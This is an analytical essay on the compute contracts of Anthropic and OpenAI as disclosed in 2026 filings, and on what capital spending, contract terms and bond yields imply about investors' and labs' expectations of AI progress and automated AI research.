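Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the S-1 it filed on 26 October, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. On 2 November Anthropic reported a total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The difference of almost $100 billion between the last two figures was mostly due to different counting, though some contracts did grow, including the one with Google, whose minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. By 10 November the total had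 reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The table lists five of the largest contracts. The dates and most of the cloud figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The latest Microsoft and Broadcom figures come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026), by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, which took them from the final prospectus of 19 November.

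| Supplier | Amount | Period | Exit rights and other flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud services) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
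| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $125.2 billion | Five years | Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of rent by issuing notes to Broadcom |

Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Much of the rest of the total is leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. It had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. Other companies buy the chips and build the data centres, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic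 has promised to pay rent.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total either depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise finance, or comes with termination rights, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site.

Subtracting the conditional $213.8 billion would leave about $682 billion, but this isn't a reliable figure for what Anthropic must pay. The conditional amount doesn't seem to include the SpaceX fees that Anthropic can avoid by giving notice, because only $4.3 billion of it falls due in the year to September 2027, while four months of those fees at the full rate would be about $12 billion. The total also leaves out some likely costs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*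 (2026) mentions another $150–175 billion for agreements without a fixed price, which probably includes the Google chips that Anthropic has agreed to take between 2028 and 2031.

### The 90-day exit from the SpaceX contract

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could leave with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that under the June terms neither company could give notice in the first three months. The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, starting in December 2026, and moved the earliest notice dates to January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

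From the start of December, Anthropic is therefore obliged to pay four to six months of fees, or roughly $12–19 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements. This is a small part of the $120.5 billion in most lists of its commitments. Kahn's "at least" $475 billion includes the whole SpaceX amount, so the true minimum was lower.

SpaceX can also withdraw. In June it told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could withdraw before the replacement is ready.

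Flexible compute is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. It attributed most of its $567 million operating loss to this spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. A lab that wants to be able to cut back if AI progress slows has to pay more every month, which makes long contracts attractive even to executives who are unsure how fast AI will progress.

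### Whether ordinary revenue can cover Anthropic's contracts

Sociologists' account of how promises become requirements applies to automated AI research only if the labs can't pay their bills without it. Anthropic's figures suggest that the company can probably pay without it, at least for the contracts it has already signed.

Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Its commitments require it to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. But before it sold shares to the public in November, it already had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover that first year of payments without any revenue growth.

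The payments due by the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. To keep to that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times the third-quarter rate. That is a large increase, but Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% in the previous three months. Most of the remaining $449 billion is due between 2031 and 2045, at about $30 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore meet these commitments by selling more coding tools and business software, without automating AI research. However, it would probably have to sign further contracts to keep up with its rivals, which would require more revenue.

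The main risk is that customers leave. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In December 2025, Amodei said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. If so, even its pessimistic forecasts must now be high enough to justify $900 billion of contracts. Outsiders can't check whether the forecasts rose because of sales or because of expectations about recursive self-improvement.

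The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush of contracts to unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's products. On this account, Anthropic was responding to customers it couldn't serve, so the contracts are weak evidence of when it expects to automate research. But the same chips can run experiments or serve customers, so a company that wanted them for both could truthfully mention only the customers.

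Anthropic is also unlikely to engage in risk-shifting currently. Its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so its owners have far more to lose than the owners of a lab close to bankruptcy.

### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $856 billion

OpenAI's commitments are harder to establish because its best-known totals measure different things.

| Total | Audience | Period | What it covers |
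|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (October 2025) | The public | About eight years | The full cost of about 30 gigawatts of data centres |
| About $600 billion (February 2026) | Investors | Up to 2030 | Compute |
| About $856 billion (July 2026) | A partner in a computing deal | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure |

OpenAI is not legally bound to pay any of these totals. Altman described the $1.4 trillion as commitments, but it included agreements at very different stages. Nvidia, for instance, had signed only a letter of intent. The February figure was a target, and the July figure was a projection in a private presentation that the Financial Times obtained. Stan (2026) compared the projection with the February target in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

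Much of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may come from the shorter period. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years. Spending would have started low and risen, so OpenAI probably intended to spend less than that by 2030. The July projection of $856 billion could therefore be close to the original plan, or above it. It is 43% higher than the February target, although Stan cautions that some of the difference may be due to the word "infrastructure". The audiences also differed. In February OpenAI had reason to reassure investors that it wasn't overspending, while a computing partner would want to see that it planned to buy a lot.

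In the July presentation, OpenAI also projected revenue would rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Over those five years, it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, down from $305 billion in its May projection. It could raise its compute spending while using less of its own cash because partners were paying for much of the construction.

Signed contracts are a better measure of what OpenAI owes. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of them at face value, including some amounts that are only upper limits. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion and Amazon for $138 billion. Most of these contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so the amount OpenAI must pay may be much lower. The contracts exceed the February target by $130 billion. Both figures could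 be right if some payments fall after 2030, as they do under the Amazon contract, or if OpenAI can cancel more than outsiders know.

Anthropic's S-1 is a reason to treat such figures with care. Before the filing, the press had put Anthropic's Google contract at $200 billion over five years. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the S-1 gives a minimum of $114.5 billion over more than seven years, though the two figures may not cover the same agreements.

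OpenAI's signed contracts total about 20 times its expected 2026 revenue. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in contracts for Anthropic, which is less than Anthropic's own total. AIStockWire's figure would be about 13 times Anthropic's 2026 revenue if fourth-quarter sales only matched those in the third quarter. If commitments create pressure to find a large new source of income, OpenAI should be under more pressure than Anthropic, unless OpenAI's contracts are easier to exit.

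In the February reset, OpenAI changed a target and an estimate, but its legal obligations grew. A week after news of the lower target, it agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon. The reset therefore doesn't show how a lab behaves when its commitments shrink. If OpenAI's claims about automated research didn't soften afterwards, that wouldn't count against the pressure account.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

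For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft openly depended on technical progress, because some of Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through the companies' announcements. The difficulty of declaring AGI changed more over the years than who would gain from an early declaration.

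When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board would decide when it had built them. Declaring AGI early would therefore have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and compute and could hardly risk the dispute that an early declaration would have caused. The clause was probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations, and the threat was stronger when AGI seemed close.

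A 2023 agreement added a financial definition of AGI, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI still had reason to want an early declaration, but it could no longer make one on technical grounds alone. A system that automated all of OpenAI's research wouldn't have qualified unless it could also generate that much profit, while an extremely profitable chatbot might have. Because the definition required only the ability to generate the profits, OpenAI could have used an optimistic forecast to support its case. Microsoft still preferred a late declaration but had less to fear from an early one, because it was among the investors who would receive those profits.

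In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way.

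Under these terms, an early verdict could have been worth a lot to OpenAI. Press reports put Microsoft's share at about 20% of revenue. If that applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, the share would be about $7 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2030 on the July projections. Microsoft would have lost the same amount, although it also owned about 27% of OpenAI and would have gained if AGI made the company more valuable. To benefit, OpenAI would have had to convince a panel of outsiders, not just make bold public claims.

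The companies removed the incentive on 27 April 2026. OpenAI now pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Neither company now gains under the contract if OpenAI declares AGI early or late. OpenAI may reach the cap sooner if its revenue grows quickly, whether that revenue comes from AGI or from ordinary subscriptions.

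The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to say that AGI had arrived, but it can't explain why the company emphasised recursive self-improvement in September 2026. OpenAI had secured the clause in 2019, long before its largest compute contracts, and lost it more than four months before publishing its September pieces on the subject.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and the other $35 billion later. According to the technology news site GeekWire's reading of Amazon's filings, Amazon can buy the remaining shares whenever it wants, but it must buy them if either of two events occurs.

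Two events can require Amazon to buy all the remaining OpenAI shares it has committed to buy. One is a public offering by OpenAI. After filing for it confidentially, OpenAI can notify Amazon, which must then buy the shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public S-1, whichever is later. The other is a milestone that the filing calls a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to buy. The published version leaves out the definition. Amazon's obligation expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies end their wider collaboration agreement, which isn't public either.

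The Verge and others speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This rules out a clause like Microsoft's, under which a partner would lose its rights when AGI arrived, but taken literally it doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI. Still, a loosely worded answer in a television interview isn't evidence that the milestone is AGI, and the companies could have chosen a condition unrelated to research. People outside the deal therefore can't properly count the $35 billion as a reward for technical progress.

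The milestone may also matter less than the speculation suggests. Amazon seems to have fixed the price per share in February. If OpenAI's shares rise in value, Amazon will want to buy them at the old price anyway, though it may prefer to wait until late 2028. OpenAI needs to be able to force a purchase mainly if the shares have lost value or if it needs the money soon. It can also get the money through a public offering, without reaching the milestone.

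OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls nine months before Amazon's obligation expires. The two dates don't appear to be connected, since OpenAI announced the target in October 2025, four months before it signed with Amazon.

### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Amazon made a similar agreement with Anthropic in April 2026, with clearer conditions. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more in installments of $5 billion. According to Zinner, each installment becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic therefore receives more of Amazon's money as it takes on more of Amazon's compute, which it has to pay for.

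Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Access to this money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and partly on conditions in other compute agreements. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion, which may include the shares Google had already agreed to buy. The contracts Anthropic published leave out the revenue targets and the amounts of capacity in Amazon's milestones, but they give the type of each milestone.

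Anthropic can defer rent on Broadcom's equipment by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic deferred $10 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion. The arrangement gives Anthropic more time to earn the revenue it needs, but it will owe more if that revenue doesn't come.

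Seven suppliers also bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering in November, at the same price as the public. Google and Nvidia each invested $10 billion, the chip maker AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each. An arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips, invested the remaining $500 million. Google, whose models compete with Anthropic's, now owns 13.4% of the company.

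OpenAI has similar arrangements. Nvidia put $30 billion into the same funding round as Amazon. Amazon's full $50 billion would cover half of the additional $100 billion that OpenAI promised to spend on Amazon's cloud over eight years. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. OpenAI must also reach technical milestones for getting the chips to work at scale, which it could do without any advance in automated research.

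Lucent similarly helped to finance its own sales by lending to Winstar. But Winstar had little other income, whereas Anthropic collected $17 billion from customers in one quarter. Lucent also stood to gain mainly from selling equipment, while Amazon and Google own large stakes in the labs they supply. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore cost Amazon more than losing the contract would. Suppliers with stakes like this have a financial reason to encourage optimism about AI, whatever the labs owe them.

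Smaller suppliers depend even more on that optimism. Nscale, a young cloud company, expects annual payments from Anthropic of about 23 times its own revenue. It has to persuade lenders that Anthropic will keep growing before it can build the capacity Anthropic has ordered. If the lenders lose confidence, Anthropic may not get its chips, but it may also escape part of its commitment.

### What the disclosed terms reward

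No disclosed term currently pays a lab for automating AI research. Google's later payments to Anthropic depend partly on revenue, and Amazon's depend on capacity. OpenAI can obtain Amazon's $35 billion by going public. The AGI clause came closer than any other disclosed term to rewarding a research result, but it used a profit test for part of the time it was in force. The redacted milestone could be an exception, as could terms in OpenAI's unpublished contracts with companies such as Oracle.

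The absence of research milestones is informative because suppliers knew the labs' plans. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. If suppliers had thought that their payments depended on recursive self-improvement, they could have asked for milestones like those in drug development, where drug companies pay a biotechnology firm after each successful clinical trial. Suppliers may have left milestones out because automated research is hard to define, as Microsoft and OpenAI found with AGI. Or they may have expected revenue from ordinary customers to cover the payments.

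These contracts therefore encourage recursive self-improvement only indirectly, if at all, and their terms create different incentives. A revenue target based on the previous 12 months rewards a lab for serving customers now, even if that takes chips away from research. A capacity milestone rewards it for acquiring chips, which it can use for customers or research. A payment that depends on a public offering rewards it for persuading investors, and a convincing account of automated research could help with that long before the research succeeds. If the contracts have changed labs' behaviour, the change should be easier to find in what labs tell investors than in how they divide their chips between customers and research.

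## What the level of investment implies about expected progress

The disclosed contracts don't pay labs for automating research, but the amount invested in compute could still show how much progress companies expect. Economists infer what people want or expect from what they choose to do, a method they call revealed preference. For example, a baker who buys a second oven probably expects to sell more bread. The inference works only if firms maximise value, investing exactly when they expect the returns to cover the cost.

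### Capital expenditure and its share of GDP

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure.

| Five companies' capital expenditure | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
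| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

For comparison, investment in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The percentages in the table overstate AI investment in the United States, because the companies also build abroad. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses American national accounts instead. Business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. The boom has therefore added a little over 1% of GDP to the usual level of this spending.

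The forecast for 2026 was slightly low. It included $690 billion for the four companies other than Oracle, but by October those four expected to spend $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). One research firm expects capital expenditure to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow this year (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). To spend much more, these companies will have to borrow, sell shares or earn more from customers.

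### The productivity gain that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies keep adding AI capital until the last dollar just pays for itself. Investors want a 15% return and the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so an extra dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year. Each further dollar earns less than the one before unless AI becomes more productive. If productivity doubles, companies can double their capital before the return falls back to 40 cents. The growth in the capital they want therefore shows how much they expect productivity to grow.

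In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out that year, they owned $620 billion of capital. After another year's wear, $465 billion would be left. They are expected to spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, which, added to the remaining capital, makes $2,917 billion. This total has to cover the larger stock they want and the replacement of a quarter of it in each of the next three years, so it must equal 1.75 times that stock. The companies therefore want about $1,670 billion of capital, or 2.7 times what they had. On this reasoning, managers believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold.

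The calculation assumes that the new investment will earn the required 15% and no more. Companies that expect a higher return must be counting on a larger rise in productivity. "Productivity" here doesn't have to mean smarter models, because a rise in what customers will pay for the same computing would produce the same figures.

The result depends heavily on 2027, which accounts for 44% of the spending. No company has published a figure for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and executives' statements. Applying their method to 2024–2026 alone gives a rise of about 2.0. Their 2027 estimate may be too low, though. It implies growth of 44%, while the analyst firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend 60% more, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

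The implied rise, calculated separately for each company, ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's high figure doesn't necessarily mean that its managers believe in AI the most, because to justify building data centres for OpenAI, they need only believe that OpenAI will pay.

### Growth scenarios and recursive self-improvement

A 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity would add only about 5% to American GDP, because the AI sector started at about 3% of the economy. To explore what might follow, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in 2029 and again in 2030.

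| Scenario | Chance | Further 2.7-fold rises | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | None | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 50% | One | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 25% | Two | 58% | 39% |

The 50% figure was chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and was not derived from investment data. Only the moderate scenario follows from the spending. It would add about 0.8% a year to growth, which is a lot for one technology, but it doesn't require AI to do any AI research. Companies could justify everything they plan to spend up to 2027 by selling enough coding tools, advertising and business software. Even the "singularity" scenario adds only 8.3% a year, close to the rate at which China's income per person grew between 1990 and 2020.

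The model can't be used to detect recursive self-improvement, because it assumes that further gains are all the same size and arrive by chance, so a gain in 2029 doesn't make one in 2030 any more likely. If AI were improving itself with the ratio R above 1, each gain would produce a larger one. High spending could come from managers who expect a self-improving AI or from managers who have never thought about it.

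The spending also implies much less progress than some executives predict. Wachter and Wachter treat Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers who produce $52 trillion a year, which would be about 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027. That would take roughly three further rises, one more than in their singularity scenario. Amodei may be exaggerating, but he doesn't run any of the five companies, and shareholders in Amazon or Microsoft may be more cautious than he is.

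Wachter and Wachter note that their method identifies the gain that managers believe has happened, which may differ from the actual gain. Managers can all be too optimistic. They can also overbuild without being wrong about the technology. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market, they have built twice what the market needs. A company whose creditors would bear much of the loss needs less optimism to make the same investment, as in the earlier example of a lab with capped losses. Conversely, timid managers, or companies that want to keep prices high, may invest less than their beliefs would justify.

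### How an overvaluation could leave lasting capital

Even if investors are too optimistic, the boom could change the economy permanently. Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. As AI capital takes over tasks from workers, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a larger stock of capital worth maintaining, so an economy that has built up enough AI capital can keep it.

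Investors with accurate expectations wouldn't move the economy up from the low level. They would pay a high price for AI capital only if its returns justified the price at every stage, and in the early stages the returns are too low. Moving up requires investors who overestimate the returns for a while. Their optimism raises the price of AI companies, which encourages the companies to build.

The outcome then depends on whether investors' optimism falls faster than the optimism required to sustain the boom. Investors gradually lose optimism because the high returns don't appear, but the economy also needs less of it as capital accumulates. In Caballero's formula, an initial belief in an extra return of x₀ shrinks to x₀/(1 + h₀t) after t years, where h₀ measures how quickly investors learn. If h₀ is 0.5, investors who begin by expecting an extra 6% a year will expect an extra 3% after two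 years and 2% after four. If the boom still requires them to expect an extra 4% after two years, prices crash and the economy slides back to the low level, but if it requires only 2% by then, building continues. Modest optimism that lasts can therefore succeed where greater optimism that fades quickly fails. Prices eventually fall in both cases, but after a success the capital remains.

Abundant AI capital in 2035 wouldn't prove that investors in 2026 judged its returns correctly. Wachter and Wachter's method would also correctly classify Caballero's mistaken investors as believers in a large productivity gain. Caballero doesn't estimate how close the real economy is to the point where AI capital can sustain itself. In his illustrative figures, capital loses 5% of its value a year. Wachter and Wachter use 25% for AI equipment, so a boom in chips would probably have to last longer to leave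 much capital behind.

The high level of capital in Caballero's model doesn't represent recursive self-improvement either, because AI in the model never gets better at producing AI. The optimism comes from investors misreading evidence about returns, not from companies that have signed contracts. Caballero explains how belief could lead to investment, but doesn't explain how capital commitments could produce that belief.

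### What bond investors expect

Most bond investors don't owe anyone money for compute, so their expectations are a useful comparison. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that people who expect advanced AI soon should save less, because they will either be much richer or, if AI kills everyone, have no use for savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. In a common textbook model, one more percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by about one point. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, so the economists concluded that markets either didn't expect such AI within that time or were badly wrong.

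Real rates have risen since. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The 10-year rate had reached 2.95% by early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Halperin thinks that rates would be far higher if markets were as confident as some people in San Francisco that annual growth will reach 30% within the next couple of decades, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

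Current rates are therefore evidence against the most dramatic forecasts but reveal little about milder ones. In one version of Wachter and Wachter's model, even the singularity scenario raises the safe interest rate only from 3.6% to 4.2%. Rates also move for other reasons. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* explains that technology companies are pushing rates up by borrowing heavily to build data centres. In November, yields rose because investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise rates to fight inflation (MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026)).

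*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tries to isolate the effect of AI news on US government bond yields. It examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

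The statistical evidence is moderate. Andrews and Farboodi corrected for testing many bonds at once and looked at 15 trading days on either side of each release. If releases had no effect, falls this large would occur about 4% of the time under one test and 8% under another. With 30 days on either side, the figures rise to 13% and 15%.

The direction is also the opposite of what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument predicts for good news about AI. Read through a standard model, the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or slightly lower odds of extinction or unlimited abundance. Economists have proposed less peculiar explanations:

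- Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth brings the government much more tax without much more spending. Its debt becomes safer, so it can borrow more cheaply.
- Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026)). In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he had modelled people competing to build up wealth before the technology arrives, which pushes rates up.

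If one economist can derive both a rise and a fall in interest rates from the same expectation, we can't infer much about what investors believe from the direction rates move. Investors may care more about who gains from AI than about how fast it improves. Andrews and Farboodi note that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, the subject of Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

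Share prices are also hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI agents, argues that people who fear AI will take their income may buy AI shares as insurance and accept a poor expected return. Bond investors seem to take AI news seriously, but their trades neither confirm nor rule out the beliefs behind the spending.

### Cahn's argument that only AGI could justify the spending

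In 2025, companies were discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would be enough to justify such proposals. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were mostly trying to sell existing AI more widely, while the labs, Oracle, Meta and the cloud company CoreWeave were betting on AGI.

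Cahn also noticed that prominent researchers were becoming more cautious as the spending grew. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that pre-training, the stage in which models learn from huge amounts of text, was dead. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, forecast "a decade of agents" instead of AGI in 2027. In an essay that Sequoia Capital published in December 2025, Cahn described a new consensus that AGI would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest.

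Cahn's observation is evidence against the simplest version of the pressure account, in which investment pushes people towards bolder beliefs. If that version were right, forecast timelines should have shortened during the largest increase in spending the industry had seen. The observation fits better with the view that forecasts follow technical progress, because Cahn attributed the change in forecasts partly to disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of that summer.

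Cahn's examples are weaker evidence about people who have to pay for the compute. Sutskever and Karpathy had both left OpenAI and weren't responsible for its bills. Altman was, but in the June 2025 essay that Cahn cites as a retreat, he began by declaring that the "takeoff" had started. OpenAI signed its largest contracts after that and then set a date for an automated AI researcher. Pressure could still have affected executives while independent researchers became more doubtful.

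Revenue in 2026 has been much higher than one would expect from Cahn's argument. When he wrote, OpenAI was earning over $12 billion a year from ChatGPT and Anthropic over $5 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and Anthropic about $4.8 billion, according to A Letter a Day (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's projection for 2026 together come to about $104 billion a year, six times the total Cahn gave. The two companies have earned their revenue without AGI, mostly from subscriptions and coding tools.

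That is still far too little for the proposals he was criticising. At Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would cost $1–1.5 trillion a year, so $104 billion would pay for about 7 to 10. It is also too little for the spending now taking place. In Wachter and Wachter's model, capital of $1,670 billion has to earn 40% a year, or about $670 billion, after other costs. Some of that will come from other cloud customers and from advertising. Tunguz, in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, puts the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with Google's up 82% in a year. But these totals include office software, ordinary web hosting and payments from the labs, and they are revenue rather than profit. The spending can pay off without AGI if revenue keeps growing quickly for several more years.

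The revenue shows that the cautious researchers' timelines were a poor guide to what customers would pay for. It doesn't show that they were wrong about AGI, because a product can sell very well without being AGI. Cahn's view that progress had tapered off also looks wrong now, since OpenAI has a system that it considers a research intern. In *AI in 2026*, he went on to predict a "Year of Delays" for data centres and AGI but faster adoption by users, and he was right about adoption. In January 2026, two of his colleagues at Sequoia Capital declared in their essay *2026* that AGI "is here, now", by which they meant agents that can work for a long time without help. These two views came from one firm within weeks of each other, which suggests that some of the movement in timelines comes from differing definitions of AGI.

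### Why spending can't independently measure belief

Revealed preference treats belief as the cause of spending. If commitments also change what managers believe, spending will reflect that change too. Suppose the evidence supports a 2.7-fold rise in productivity, and managers believe it. Now suppose the evidence supports only a 1.8-fold rise, but managers who have already signed large contracts persuade themselves of 2.7. The companies would spend the same amount in both cases, and Wachter and Wachter's method would give 2.7 for each.

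That figure can't be used to test whether commitments affect belief, because it uses commitments as the measure of belief. Labs with large commitments would always appear to have bold beliefs.

Spending by cloud companies isn't an independent check on the labs' beliefs. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy. If an overly optimistic lab signs a contract and its supplier builds a data centre, the same optimism appears in both companies' figures, so an investor who treats them as two informed opinions is double-counting.

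Some spending also reflects what managers believed when they committed to it. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, up from $92.7 billion in June 2025, and some won't start until 2031.

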